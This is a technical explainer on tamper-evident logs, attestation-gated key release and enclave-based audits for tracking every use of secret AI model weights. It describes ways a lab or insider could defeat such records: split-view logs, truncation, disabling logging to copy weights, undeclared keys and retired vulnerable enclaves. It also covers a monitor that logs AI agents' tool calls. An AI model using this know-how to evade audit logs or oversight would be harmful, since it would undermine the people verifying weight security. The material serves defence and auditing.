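old root:  99 with 61                 ->  24
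new root:  61 with 71 -> 80,
           then 99 with 80            ->  57
```

Both results match the signed values. Both roots were computed from 99 and 61, which together commit the lab to all six old entries, so the lab has only added to the log. With the toy formula, a cheat could find a substitute entry with the same hash after a few dozen tries, but a real hash function prevents this.

Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and an inclusion proof gains one hash. For a log of 2<sup>30</sup> entries, or about a billion, the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes in total. Proving inclusion in a hash chain of the same length would take about half a billion hashes on average, or 17 gigabytes. A consistency proof for the tree would need at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes, by the bound that Laurie and colleagues give.

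Writing to such a log is fast enough for most purposes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core in 2009, or about 150 million a day.

Efficient proofs matter because the log is tamper-evident only if someone requests them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if a keeper knows nobody will check a particular log head, the keeper can alter the entries it covers. They conclude that every log head must have some chance of being audited, and that at least one auditor must be honest.

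### Different logs for different people

Even regular audits can miss that a lab keeps two logs. Suppose entry 2 records a copy of the weights going to a contractor. The lab shows a regulator the true log and shows its customers a second log without that entry. Each log has its own valid log heads and passes every inclusion and consistency check, because each auditor compares new log heads only with those it has already seen. This attack is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues admit that it defeats the audits in their specification, and they leave the remedy to other documents.

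The lab takes a lasting risk, because once the two logs differ, no consistency proof can ever connect them. It has to maintain both and keep the regulator and the customers from ever comparing the log heads they receive. If they find two signed log heads for the same number of entries with different roots, they have proof of misconduct that they can show to anyone.

Crosby and Wallach suggest forcing the comparison either by having auditors pass log heads to one another or by having the keeper publish each log head where everyone will see the same one. Another way is to appoint **witnesses**, independent parties that countersign log heads. Each witness remembers the last log head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Outsiders then reject any log head without enough witness signatures. Suppose there are five witnesses and a log head needs four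 signatures. Two conflicting log heads would need eight signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does.

This arrangement suits confidential records because witnesses handle only hashes and don't need to read the entries. How much assurance it provides depends on who the witnesses are. Five companies that all rely on the lab for business provide little more assurance than one, and a foreign government would presumably want to run a witness itself.

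Haber and Stornetta's second scheme is designed to stop a cheat from choosing signers who will lie for him. The hash of a document determines, in effect at random, which k people from a public list must sign it. If a fraction ε of the people on the list are dishonest, a cheat must try about (1/ε)<sup>k</sup> documents before finding one whose signers are all dishonest. Even if 90% of them would lie, requiring 500 signatures would mean nearly 10<sup>23</sup> attempts. The scheme needs a large pool of people ready to sign at short notice, which would be hard to assemble for a few AI labs. In Schneier and Kelsey's more modest scheme, separate logging machines regularly enter one another's latest fingerprints in their own logs. Rival labs could do the same, and each would then hold evidence if another changed its log.

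### Missing and late entries

An intruder usually wants to remove the most recent entries, which record the break-in. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. It works against a simple hash chain because the first 990 entries of a 1,000-entry chain are themselves a valid chain. An outsider who last saw the log at entry 950 would see nothing wrong with a log that ends at 990.

Publishing log heads on a fixed schedule limits how many entries an attacker can remove unnoticed. If a log has 1,000 entries and the last published head covers 995, the attacker can remove only the last five. Ma and Tsudik object that making a machine write entries at fixed intervals wastes resources, because real events come in bursts. Laurie and colleagues avoid this problem by scheduling the log heads instead of the entries. If nothing new has arrived by the deadline, the keeper must sign the same root again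 with a new timestamp, so everyone can see that something is wrong if a log head is missing.

The keeper can also accept a record and then hold it back. In Certificate Transparency, specified by Laurie and colleagues, the keeper must return a signed receipt for each record it accepts. The receipt promises that the record will be added to the tree within a fixed time, called the "maximum merge delay". Each log announces its own limit, and the specification sets no maximum. After that time, anyone with a receipt can demand an inclusion proof. If the keeper cannot provide one, the receipt is evidence that it broke its promise.

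This remedy is harder to apply to weights. In Certificate Transparency, the receipts are held by people who have no reason to protect the log's keeper. When a lab's server reports to a log that the lab also runs, the lab holds both the record and the receipt and can discard them. The lab can be held to a deadline only if someone outside it gets each receipt as it is issued.

Published log heads also help reveal backdated entries. If a lab adds an entry in June but dates it March, the log heads published in March will not cover it. An outsider can therefore tell roughly when the lab added the entry.

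### Certificate Transparency and the power to refuse

Certificate Transparency is the main precedent for such logs. When a browser opens a website, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site is genuine. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can vouch for almost any site. In 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for google.com and other sites. Anyone with such a certificate could impersonate the site. As Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) recount in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, the attack led to Certificate Transparency, in which authorities enter the certificates they issue in public Merkle-tree logs.

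Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs do not prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, and a logged certificate is not necessarily genuine. In 2015, Google found in the logs that Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, had signed a precertificate, a binding statement that it would issue a certificate, for google.com without Google's permission. After further failures at Symantec's authorities, Google's Chrome browser stopped trusting their certificates.

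This worked partly because each record had someone well placed to check it. Google knew which certificates it had requested, so it could recognise one that it hadn't. It also worked because browsers could refuse certificates that were not in a log. Laurie and colleagues intended browsers to do this, "effectively forcing" authorities to log every certificate they issued. Chrome has required new public certificates to be logged since 2018. An authority can still issue a certificate without logging it, but the certificate is of little use if browsers reject it.

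Few people sign their files when nobody refuses unsigned or unlogged ones. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, lets publishers sign their uploads, but studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of its models use the feature. The main public collection of Python software also made signatures optional, and eventually dropped them after similarly low uptake. The main collection of Java software requires a signature on every package it publishes. Meiklejohn and colleagues now propose recording the signatures of openly shared models in a public log, so that users can confirm that they all received the same file. This would protect users of a public model from a tampered copy, but it would not help keep a secret model secret.

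Secret weights have no obvious equivalent of the browser, because chips do not check a log before they run a stolen file. The closest is a service that holds the decryption key, as in the NIST prototype, and releases it only for logged requests. Like that prototype, the service would not affect a copy that someone had already decrypted.

Model weights also have no equivalent of the website owner, an independent reader who knows which entries should be in the log. An engineer might notice an access recorded under her name that she never made, but she could not recognise a false entry about someone else. An outside auditor would have even less information to check entries against.

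### Unaltered is not the same as true or complete

All of these methods protect an entry once it is in the log, but none checks whether the entry was true when it was written. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client "could insert garbage", which their log will then preserve. John Kelsey, in a message quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, says the logs he designed with Schneier "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". If a lab sends its weights to a contractor and records the transfer as a routine backup, the false entry will pass every inclusion proof.

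The methods also can't show that every event produced an entry. This is the difference between a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed what it contains, and its completeness, meaning that it contains everything it should. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, illustrates how formal proofs can leave completeness out. Kao designs hash-chained records for AI systems in fields such as medicine, allows for an attacker who tries to suppress evidence, and proves three properties:

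- One record cannot serve as evidence for two different events.
- Nobody without the signing key can produce a valid record of an event that the system never signed.
- Two different sequences of records cannot lead to the same final hash.

None of the three properties covers an event that the system never recorded. The third, which Kao calls "non-equivocation", also doesn't prevent a split view, because a lab that shows two people different logs will give them different final hashes.

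Suppose an administrator turns off logging on one server for twenty minutes, copies the weights to a portable drive and turns logging back on. If turning logging off leaves no entry, the log contains no trace of the copy. The next log head still extends the previous one correctly, and every witness signs it. The third of the five claims, that nobody removed a record, is true, but the second, that only certain people or programs used the weights, may be false, and no proof from the log would reveal that.

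## How can every use of the weights be made to leave a record?

The administrator in that example could copy the weights unseen because the server could read the file whether or not logging was on. To prevent this, the lab can store the weights only in encrypted form and have a separate key service write a log entry each time it hands out the key. The administrator can still copy the encrypted file, but he can't read or use the weights without the key.

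The key service needs a reliable way to decide who gets the key. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a blog post by the company Confidential AI, describes how this works in a cluster run by Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many machines. A program presents an identity, and the service that holds the secrets relies on the cluster's central controls to have assigned that identity correctly. Anyone who takes over those controls can give the right identity to their own program. Under **attestation-gated key release**, which the NIST prototype uses, the receiving machine must pass attestation before it gets the key.

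An enclave encrypts its memory with a temporary key that disappears when the machine restarts. Confidential AI points out that machines in a large system start and stop all the time, so something has to keep a long-lived secret that many of them can share. Whoever controls that secret also controls access to the weights.

### One request from start to finish

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI lab Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes how an enclave can obtain a key. The invented example below follows the paper's steps and adds the approvals and log entry that an outsider would want.

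A **data key** encrypts the weights. The key service holds a **master key**, which encrypts ("wraps") the data key. The lab stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights.

1. At 08:40 an engineer asks to add a server to the lab's public service. Her request gives the hash of the weights, the measurement of the software that the server should run, the purpose and an expiry time. A product manager and a security officer each sign it with a personal private key.
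2. The server starts an enclave. The key service sends a nonce, and the enclave generates a new pair of transport keys. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the public transport key.
3. The key service verifies the report and both approvals. It also confirms that the measurement in the report is the one the approvers signed for.
4. The key service submits an entry to the log. The log's keeper adds it to the tree, witnesses countersign the new log head, and the keeper returns an inclusion proof.
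5. The key service checks the proof and the witnesses' signatures. It then unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public transport key and sends it.
6. The enclave recovers the data key with its private transport key, which has never left its memory, and decrypts the weights.

The messages pass through ordinary programs on the server. An attacker who controls those programs can block the exchange but can't read the data key.

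Step 4 has to come before step 5. If the service sent the key first and crashed before writing the entry, a machine would have the weights and the log would not show it. If the service writes the entry first and crashes before sending the key, the log has an entry for a key that never arrived, which is a nuisance but doesn't conceal any use of the weights.

The entry for this request might look like this:

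| Field | Value | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 09:02 | The key service |
| Two approvers | Product manager, security officer | Each approver |
| Purpose | Public service, server 212 | Both approvers |
| Hash of the weights | 9f3c… | Both approvers |
| Measurement of the receiving machine | 7b1e… | The server's chip, in its report; both approvers, in the request |
| Key identifier | K-14 | The key service |
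| Expiry | 3 March, 21:00 | Both approvers |

The key service also signs the entry as a whole. The log's keeper and the witnesses sign the log head that covers it.

A large model usually consists of many files, so the lab has to define what "the hash of the weights" means. A format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the whole list once. A hash of that list could serve as the hash of the weights.

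Some of these fields are much harder to falsify than others. The chip's signature supports the measurement, and published log heads limit how far the key service could misstate the time. The enclave can check the decrypted weights against their hash. But no machine can check the purpose. The two approvals stop someone who has stolen one employee's credentials, and they make it harder for an employee to act alone. They don't protect against a lab whose managers tell both employees to sign, unless one approver works for somebody else.

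Two people also can't approve every restart. A lab with 500 servers that renew every 12 hours would generate 1,000 entries a day, which is too many for the approvers even though the log could easily store them. They would probably approve servers in batches, such as any server with a given measurement for the next month, and each entry would cite the batch approval.

Each entry records that a machine opened the weights but includes little about what the machine did with them. Server 212, for example, could answer a million questions before 21:00 without adding another line to the log.

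### When a measurement does not match

Suppose that at 14:00 an engineer rebuilds the serving program so that it writes extra diagnostic data to disk. The server restarts and requests the key again. Its attestation report is genuine and fresh, but the measurement is now c402…, and the approvers signed for 7b1e…. The key service refuses the request, so the server can't decrypt the weights file. The service logs the refusal with both values.

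The key service can't determine whether the change was a harmless improvement or a tool for theft, so someone has to review the new program and approve its measurement. Because each approval lets one more program read the weights, the log should also record changes to the approved list.

The lab also has to remove old programs from the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attacks, in which an attacker starts a retired version of the program that has a known flaw. If that version's measurement is still on the list, the key service will send it the key, the log will show an ordinary, approved key release, and the attacker can use the flaw to extract the weights.

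### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open format for this kind of key release. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that some customers insist on running a lab's model on infrastructure they control. Once the weights leave the lab's servers, the lab has a contract but no technical way to enforce it. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says WCM "protects the model from the customer". Here the customer is the prover and the lab is on the verifying side, although the lab is usually the prover when outsiders ask about weight security.

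Siddique describes the manifest format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them: the measurements of approved serving software and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply. Both the model's builder and the custodian, which operates the key service (the "key broker"), sign the manifest. If the lab is both, an outsider learns nothing extra from the second signature.

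The customer's machine first requests a challenge, a random value that works only once. It replies with attestation evidence from the CPU and, if the manifest requires it, from the GPU. This evidence binds the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary transport key. The broker checks the certificate chains, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the model key so only the holder of that transport key can read it.

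This ties the model key to one attested launch, so attackers who relay another machine's valid report receive a key they can't decrypt.

The broker also has to be set up in advance to recognize the correct manifest. Valid signatures are not enough, because anyone can write a manifest that approves their own software and sign it with two keys of their own. In Siddique's example, the broker already stores the correct manifest's identity.

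Revocation works at two points. Before releasing a key, the broker checks whether anyone has withdrawn the credentials involved. After the release, the customer's software must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving and wipe the key. A custodian can therefore cut a customer off by refusing the next renewal, though the customer keeps access until the current interval ends.

That last step depends on the approved software working correctly and on a reliable clock, since a customer who could hold back the clock could postpone the expiry. Siddique also concedes that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. Revocation also doesn't protect weights that have already left the enclave, for example through an approved program's export function.

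The published test result, "91 checks passed", shows only that the code follows its own rules. According to Pogorelec, the public suite contains 91 conformance checks at four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 checks respectively. They cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from other models. All of them use synthetic evidence, with certificate roots made up for the test, and none cryptographically verifies GPU evidence. Siddique calls the run a self-test, "not independent certification".

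He also ran a small demonstration in which the broker released a placeholder key for the approved measurement but refused a request with a changed one, giving the reason `measurement not in accepted_measurements`. Both requests used synthetic evidence, without an enclave or model weights.

OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The vendor's own trials are better evidence than the public suite that the protocol works with real hardware, but an outsider can't repeat them by running the suite. Neither kind of test helps if an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key.

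The standard's future is unclear. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had acquired OPAQUE. A Japanese trade article, *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026), describes Anthropic taking in OPAQUE's team while the company moves towards closing. On either account, a lab with its own weights to protect now has the team behind the format, so an outsider would have more reason to want an independent implementation.

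### Who can read the weights in two larger designs

WCM specifies the release of a key. Two other documents describe the whole system around it and identify which parties should be able to see the weights in readable form.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out principles for a system in which a lab runs its model on a cloud company's servers, but they don't describe the system Anthropic uses. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is part of a reference architecture for a business that runs another company's model on infrastructure the model's owner doesn't control.

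| Party | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Model's owner | Yes, before encryption, unless training also takes place in an enclave | Yes, as the party that encrypts them |
| Cloud or platform operator | No, provided it does not control the key service | No |
| Customer or end user | No | No |
| Operator of the key service | Could decrypt them if it obtained the encrypted file | Trusted to enforce the release policy, but not to administer the machines |
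| Attested program | Yes | Yes |

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the weights may be decrypted in one enclave or two. Some accelerators could receive the encrypted weights and decrypt them internally, so the CPU only forwards data it can't decrypt. Otherwise, an enclave on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, and an attacker who breaks into either enclave can steal the weights.

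The program inside the enclave must be able to decrypt the weights, so everyone depends on it to do nothing else with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit its source code, with a reproducible build or similar proof that the finished program matches that source.

Keeping the operator of the key service away from the weights is harder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the service. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but anyone who can edit its access policy can in effect read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker with a stolen administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage, find the key that protects them, add himself to the access policy, and decrypt the file.

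If the lab runs the key service on its own machine, the cloud company no longer poses that risk. The lab then has to build a secure key store, protect its network connection, and check attestation reports correctly, and a mistake in any of these could expose the key. The service can also run inside the same enclave system as the model, so the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that SL4 and SL5 effectively require this arrangement. It is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage, and the lab may have to keep an enclave running all the time just to hold the key.

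An outsider who suspects the lab has another reason to care about the location. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service "to track down illicit uses", which helps a lab catch a thief. But if the lab runs the service as ordinary software, its administrators can delete the instruction that writes the entry. To prevent this, the lab could run the key service in an enclave, using audited code that unwraps a data key only after receiving an inclusion proof and enough witness signatures. An auditor could then attest the key service as the key service attests everything else, and removing the logging would change its measurement.

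For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs to decrypt the weights. This gives an attacker fewer chances to request the key. This approach suits a research model that a few people open once a week better than a public service whose servers restart at any hour.

NVIDIA divides control differently, between a platform operator and a key-release authority. The operator runs the machines but has no keys. The authority controls the keys, the reference values, the release policy and the audit of releases, but by default it doesn't administer any machine. A thief inside one organisation would need to get help from the other or break into it. But if the lab acts as its own key-release authority, it both decides which programs are acceptable and keeps the record of those decisions.

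NVIDIA lists threats that its architecture does not address, including vulnerable model-serving code, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels (leaks through signs such as timing or power use), physical attack, and malicious software from the model provider. In the last case, NVIDIA's concern is that the provider might spy on a customer's data, but an outsider checking a lab has the same problem because the lab usually writes the program that receives the key.

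### From training to retirement

Both designs start with finished weights, so a record of every use would have to begin earlier, during training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explicitly exclude training, fine-tuning and research, and warn that an insecure backup could defeat the whole design.

During training, the weights change at every step, and thousands of chips need them in readable form. On ordinary servers, anyone who controls the machines can copy the weights from memory. Confidential mode would protect that memory, but it would slow training, as described earlier, and require attestation across the whole cluster.

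A training run regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy months of work. A run that saves one every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 checkpoints, and one from the final week may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Nobody can approve a checkpoint's hash in advance, because nobody knows it until the file exists. The training program could instead encrypt each checkpoint inside the enclave before saving it and log the new hash. The key service has no control over checkpoints saved unencrypted to ordinary storage.

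**Fine-tuning and conversion.** Labs adjust a finished model for particular uses and often round its numbers to make the file smaller. Each version has its own hash, and the lab could encrypt each with a different key. Sharif proposes an internet standard for signing both full-precision and rounded weights, along with the training data. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that checks attestations before any model file enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. Both proposals deal mainly with tampered or misdescribed models, but the gate would also be a natural place to log each new version and the version it came from. A smaller copy made outside the gate would not appear in the log.

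Research is probably the hardest stage to record usefully. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to the weights, and they may change their code many times a day. Requiring a new approval for every change slows the work severely. But if the lab approves a general environment that runs any code a researcher types, the measurement stays the same whether she runs an experiment or copies the file. The log might then show that the weights were open on a research machine from ten until four, but not whether she copied them. RAND recommends keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices, which at least limits where someone could make such a copy.

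An encrypted backup of the weights is fairly safe as long as the key service controls the only key. But many storage systems copy whole disks automatically, and a backup made before the lab encrypted the weights would hold them in readable form. The lab also needs a backup of the master key, since losing that key would make every encrypted copy useless. Someone who restored the master key outside the key service could decrypt the weights without leaving a log entry.

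While a model is serving users, its weights are readable inside the enclaves and on the attached GPUs. The published designs apply most directly to this stage, whether the lab, a cloud company or a customer owns the servers.

Encryption makes it easier to retire a model. If one master key protects every copy, destroying that key makes them all unreadable, including any the lab has forgotten. This fails if any copy exists in readable form or under another key. It may also fail later, because a thief can keep an encrypted copy in case someone breaks the encryption or obtains the key.

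### Witnessed key ceremonies

The log is a complete record of key releases only if nobody has the master key outside the key service. If a lab generates that key on a laptop and keeps a copy there after loading it into a secure device, anyone with the laptop can unwrap the data keys without leaving a log entry, even though the device logs every release it makes.

A **key ceremony** is a scripted session in which people create an important key in front of witnesses. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, has held public ceremonies since 2010 for the key that anchors that system's security. For weights, the lab might invite an auditor and, for a treaty, representatives of another state. They would check the identity and firmware of a hardware security module, a device built to store and use keys. The device would generate the master key internally and mark it **non-exportable**,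 so it will use the key to unwrap data keys but won't output the key itself. It would then sign a statement that it created the key and that the key can't leave the device. The witnesses would sign a record of the session, and the lab would enter the key's identifier in the log.

If the device works as its maker intends, every use of that master key must now go through it, and there can't be a copy on a laptop because the key was never on one. The lab still has to make sure the device unwraps keys only for the attested key service, so the witnesses should check that restriction too.

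The backup needs the same care. It can be a second device created in the same ceremony, or the key can be split into shares so that no single holder can rebuild it. For example, if the secret is 7, the person splitting it could choose the line y = 7 + 4x and give three people its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The people with 11 and 15 can work out that the line rises by 4 each step, so its height at x = 0 is 7. A person with only 11 can't find the secret, because lines through that one point can have any height at x = 0. Real schemes use arithmetic on very large whole numbers that wraps round at a fixed limit. If an auditor holds one share, the lab another and a court the third, the lab can't restore the key without someone outside knowing.

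Non-exportable storage protects the master key but not the data key, which has to reach every enclave that runs the model. A flawed enclave that leaks this 32-byte key exposes every copy of the weights encrypted with it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with one key. A separate data key for each site would limit the damage and help an investigator work out which site had leaked.

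The ceremony also can't show that K-14 is the only key. Before the witnesses arrive, the lab could encrypt the same weights under an undeclared key, K-15, or keep the readable file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready, but an auditor who watches a lab erase one disk can't tell whether another disk holds a copy. Their stronger alternative is to train the model inside an enclave and encrypt it there, so that readable weights never exist outside. The ceremony would then have to take place before training starts, which rules out this option for a model that a lab has already trained on ordinary servers.

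## How can an outsider check confidential evidence without seeing it?

A log of key releases would help an attacker almost as much as it would help an auditor. It shows whose approval unlocks the weights, which servers open them and when, and which software a thief would need to break. The key service's configuration is just as sensitive, so a lab has good reason to refuse to give an auditor a copy of either.

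An **auditable enclave** lets an auditor check a lab's confidential records without seeing them. The lab and the auditor agree on a checking program and the measurement it should produce. An enclave starts the program, both sides check its attestation report, and the lab sends in its records, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The program examines the records and outputs a short verdict. The chip signs the verdict together with the program's measurement and a hash of the records, and the enclave shuts down. The auditor learns the verdict and which program produced it.

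*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One millionaire starts an enclave running an open-source program that takes both balances, outputs who has more and deletes the balances. Each millionaire checks the program's signed hash before sending a balance. The enclave can't verify that either balance is true, however, and a lab could feed it a false log in the same way.

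### Attestable Audits

Researchers have mostly designed such systems to check how AI models behave, not how labs guard them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, want a user to be able to confirm that the model answering them is the one that received a particular score on a safety benchmark. The model's provider won't share the weights. The auditor won't share the test questions, because the provider could use them to cheat. The design has six security goals:

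- **Model verifiability.** The attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- **Audit verifiability.** Each result is tied to an approved version of the audit.
- **Confidentiality.** The weights and the audit data stay secret.
- **Transparency.** The auditor and provider publish hashes of the enclave's software, the model and the audit, with build steps that others can verify.
- **Statelessness.** Nothing from one session remains in the enclave for the next.
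- **Output verifiability.** A user can confirm that a reply came from the audited model.

The protocol has three steps:

1. **Preparation (optional).** An enclave rounds the model's numbers to make it smaller and signs the hashes of both versions. This shows that the small model came from the large one.
2. **Audit.** The provider and the auditor each check a fresh enclave's attestation, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The test runs in a sandbox, a restricted area from which it can't interfere with the rest of the enclave. The enclave publishes one overall score, with an attestation, in a transparency log.
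3. **Use.** Another enclave fetches the audit's attestation from the log and loads the model, but stops if the model's hash doesn't match. Each reply to a user carries an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the reply and the score.

The preparation step would also be useful for weight security, because a lab could log the signed pair of hashes to show where each smaller version of a model came from.

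Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, each rounded to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversation, and ran the same prompts on ordinary machines for comparison.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Multiple-choice accuracy |
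|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, less heavily rounded model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Using the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as using the same number of cores without it, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. It cost about 48 times as much as using the GPU. The paper gives the ratio to GPU costs as 21.7, but that figure is for the ordinary processor without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a production system on GPUs with a confidential mode to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

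Besides its cost, the audit requires everyone to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' enclaves and let each outsider choose which to believe, but then one broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights and the test. Schnabl and colleagues also don't rule out that a user could extract the model by sending it many prompts.

### Attesting where a model came from

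*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and covers more of a model's life. For each operation, such as fine-tuning, the enclave hashes the inputs, runs the operation and hashes the outputs. The signed report covers these hashes and the GPU's own attestation. A verifier can then confirm that a model came from a particular base model and dataset without seeing any of them. PAL\*M can do the same for preparing data, training, rounding, benchmark tests and chat sessions.

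Training data is often too large for the enclave's memory, so the program reads it from an ordinary disk in random order. The lab could change a record after the enclave measures the dataset but before the program uses that record. As the program reads each record, PAL\*M therefore hashes it together with its position in the dataset. It multiplies these hashes and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Suppose three records have the toy hashes 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 in whatever order the program reads them. If someone replaces the second record with one that hashes to 4, the product becomes 84 and the remainder changes to 7.

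Chantasantitam and colleagues report the added time as a share of the total running time, compared with the same enclave without PAL\*M:

| Operation | Share of running time |
|---|---|
| Training a small model, with data on disk | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1–2.3% |
| Rounding a model | 4.8% |
| Benchmark tests | 0.1–11.2% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 3.8–11.4% |
| Preparing or analysing a dataset on disk | 38–43% |
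| A single prompt | 46–66% |

A single prompt is slow because PAL\*M has to hash the whole model first. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the time from about 15 seconds to 43. In a longer session, PAL\*M reuses the hash for every prompt.

The team also used Tamarin, a tool that checks security protocols mathematically, to confirm that an attacker who controls the host machine can't forge or replay the evidence. That analysis doesn't cover side channels, denial of service or physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the GPU. These omissions are serious if the lab is the suspect.

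### An illustration: checking a month of key releases

Neither system checks who has used a model's weights, but the same design could. The following example is an illustration, not a published proposal.

Suppose a lab's key service writes 1,000 log entries a day, as in the earlier example of 500 servers. It would write 31,000 entries in March, or about 31 megabytes if each takes a kilobyte. An ordinary processor can check that many entries quickly, so the auditor wouldn't need a confidential GPU. The check also wouldn't involve the slow model inference that made the Attestable Audits prototype expensive.

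The auditor gets the log heads for the end of February and the end of March directly from the witnesses. The lab and the auditor then agree on this program:

```
1. Recompute both log heads from the lab's records.
   Stop if either differs from the witnessed one.
2. For every key release in March, check that
     - two different approvers signed the request
     - the machine's measurement was on the approved list
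     - the release came before the request expired
3. Output YES if every release passes, otherwise NO.
   Add both log heads, the auditor's nonce
   and a hash of the lists used in step 2.
```

The eight-entry toy log from earlier shows why the lab can't leave out an awkward entry. Suppose entries 6 and 7 date from March. The lab supplies both in full, plus the hashes 99 and 61, which summarise the first six entries. The program combines 99 and 61 to get February's root, 24. It then hashes the two new entries to 51 and 74 and combines these with 99 and 61 to get March's root, 57. If the lab withholds entry 7 because only one person approved it, the program can't compute March's root, so it stops.

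### Where the records come from

The lab supplies all the records. The witnessed log heads prevent it from changing the entries, but they don't protect the lists of approvers and approved software. If the lab could choose those lists at the time of the check, it could approve every program in the log and always get a YES. The auditor should fix the lists in advance or require the lab to log each change to them. The auditor also needs a way to connect approvers' keys to real people, since one manager could hold two keys.

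Matching the log heads shows that the program has read every entry, but not that the key service logged every release. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) addresses a similar problem with AI agents, which act through software tools. In its design, every tool call must pass through a monitor inside an enclave. The monitor allows or blocks the call and adds it, with a sequence number, to a hash chain. The chip signs the final hash, and a verifier treats a chain without that signature as the record of an unfinished run.

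For weights, an attested key service could serve as the monitor. It would number each key release, and the auditor's program would check for gaps in the numbers. If the service holds the only copy of the master key, an unbroken sequence would be strong evidence that the log covers every use of that key, but it would not cover the use of an undeclared key such as K-15.

A lab that expects a NO can also block the verdict. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, whoever starts the enclave has no special power over it except to turn it off. PAL\*M's threat model excludes denial of service, and Attestable Audits excludes it for attackers on the network. An auditor should set a deadline and treat a missing verdict as a failure.

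### What a yes or no gives away

A monthly verdict reveals little if the question never changes, but the risk of disclosure grows when the auditor can choose new questions. Suppose the program also reports whether at least N servers received the key, and the true number is 700. The auditor asks about 512, 768 and 640, and the answers are yes, no and yes, so the number is between 640 and 767. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions are enough to find any number from 0 to 1,023.

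Overlapping questions can be just as revealing. If the verdict is YES for 1–30 March and NO for 1–31 March, the auditor knows a release on the 31st broke the rules. An attacker who obtained the answers would learn when the lab's controls failed.

The lab can limit this by agreeing in advance on the exact questions, the dates and the number of runs. A stateless enclave can't enforce the limit on runs alone, because it keeps no record of earlier ones. The lab could refuse to approve extra runs, or the program could require proof that each run was logged and count the logged runs.

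The check can leak information beyond the verdict. A log head includes the number of entries, so anyone who sees it every day can tell how busy the key service is. The lab could hide this by adding dummy entries. The program's running time may also roughly reveal how many records it read. Schnabl and colleagues did not measure leakage over repeated queries, so there is little evidence about how large these leaks would be in practice.

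### Who reviews the program

Both the lab and the auditor need to review the checking program. The lab has to make sure that it can't leak records, for example by hiding them in output that looks random. The auditor has to make sure that it applies the right test. A program that counts two valid signatures but doesn't check that they came from different people would wrongly pass a request that one engineer had signed twice, and the attestation would still be valid.

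In Attestable Audits, the auditor shows the test only to a regulator, because the provider could otherwise train on the questions. The rules for key releases don't need to be secret, so the lab and the auditor could publish the whole program and let other experts look for mistakes.

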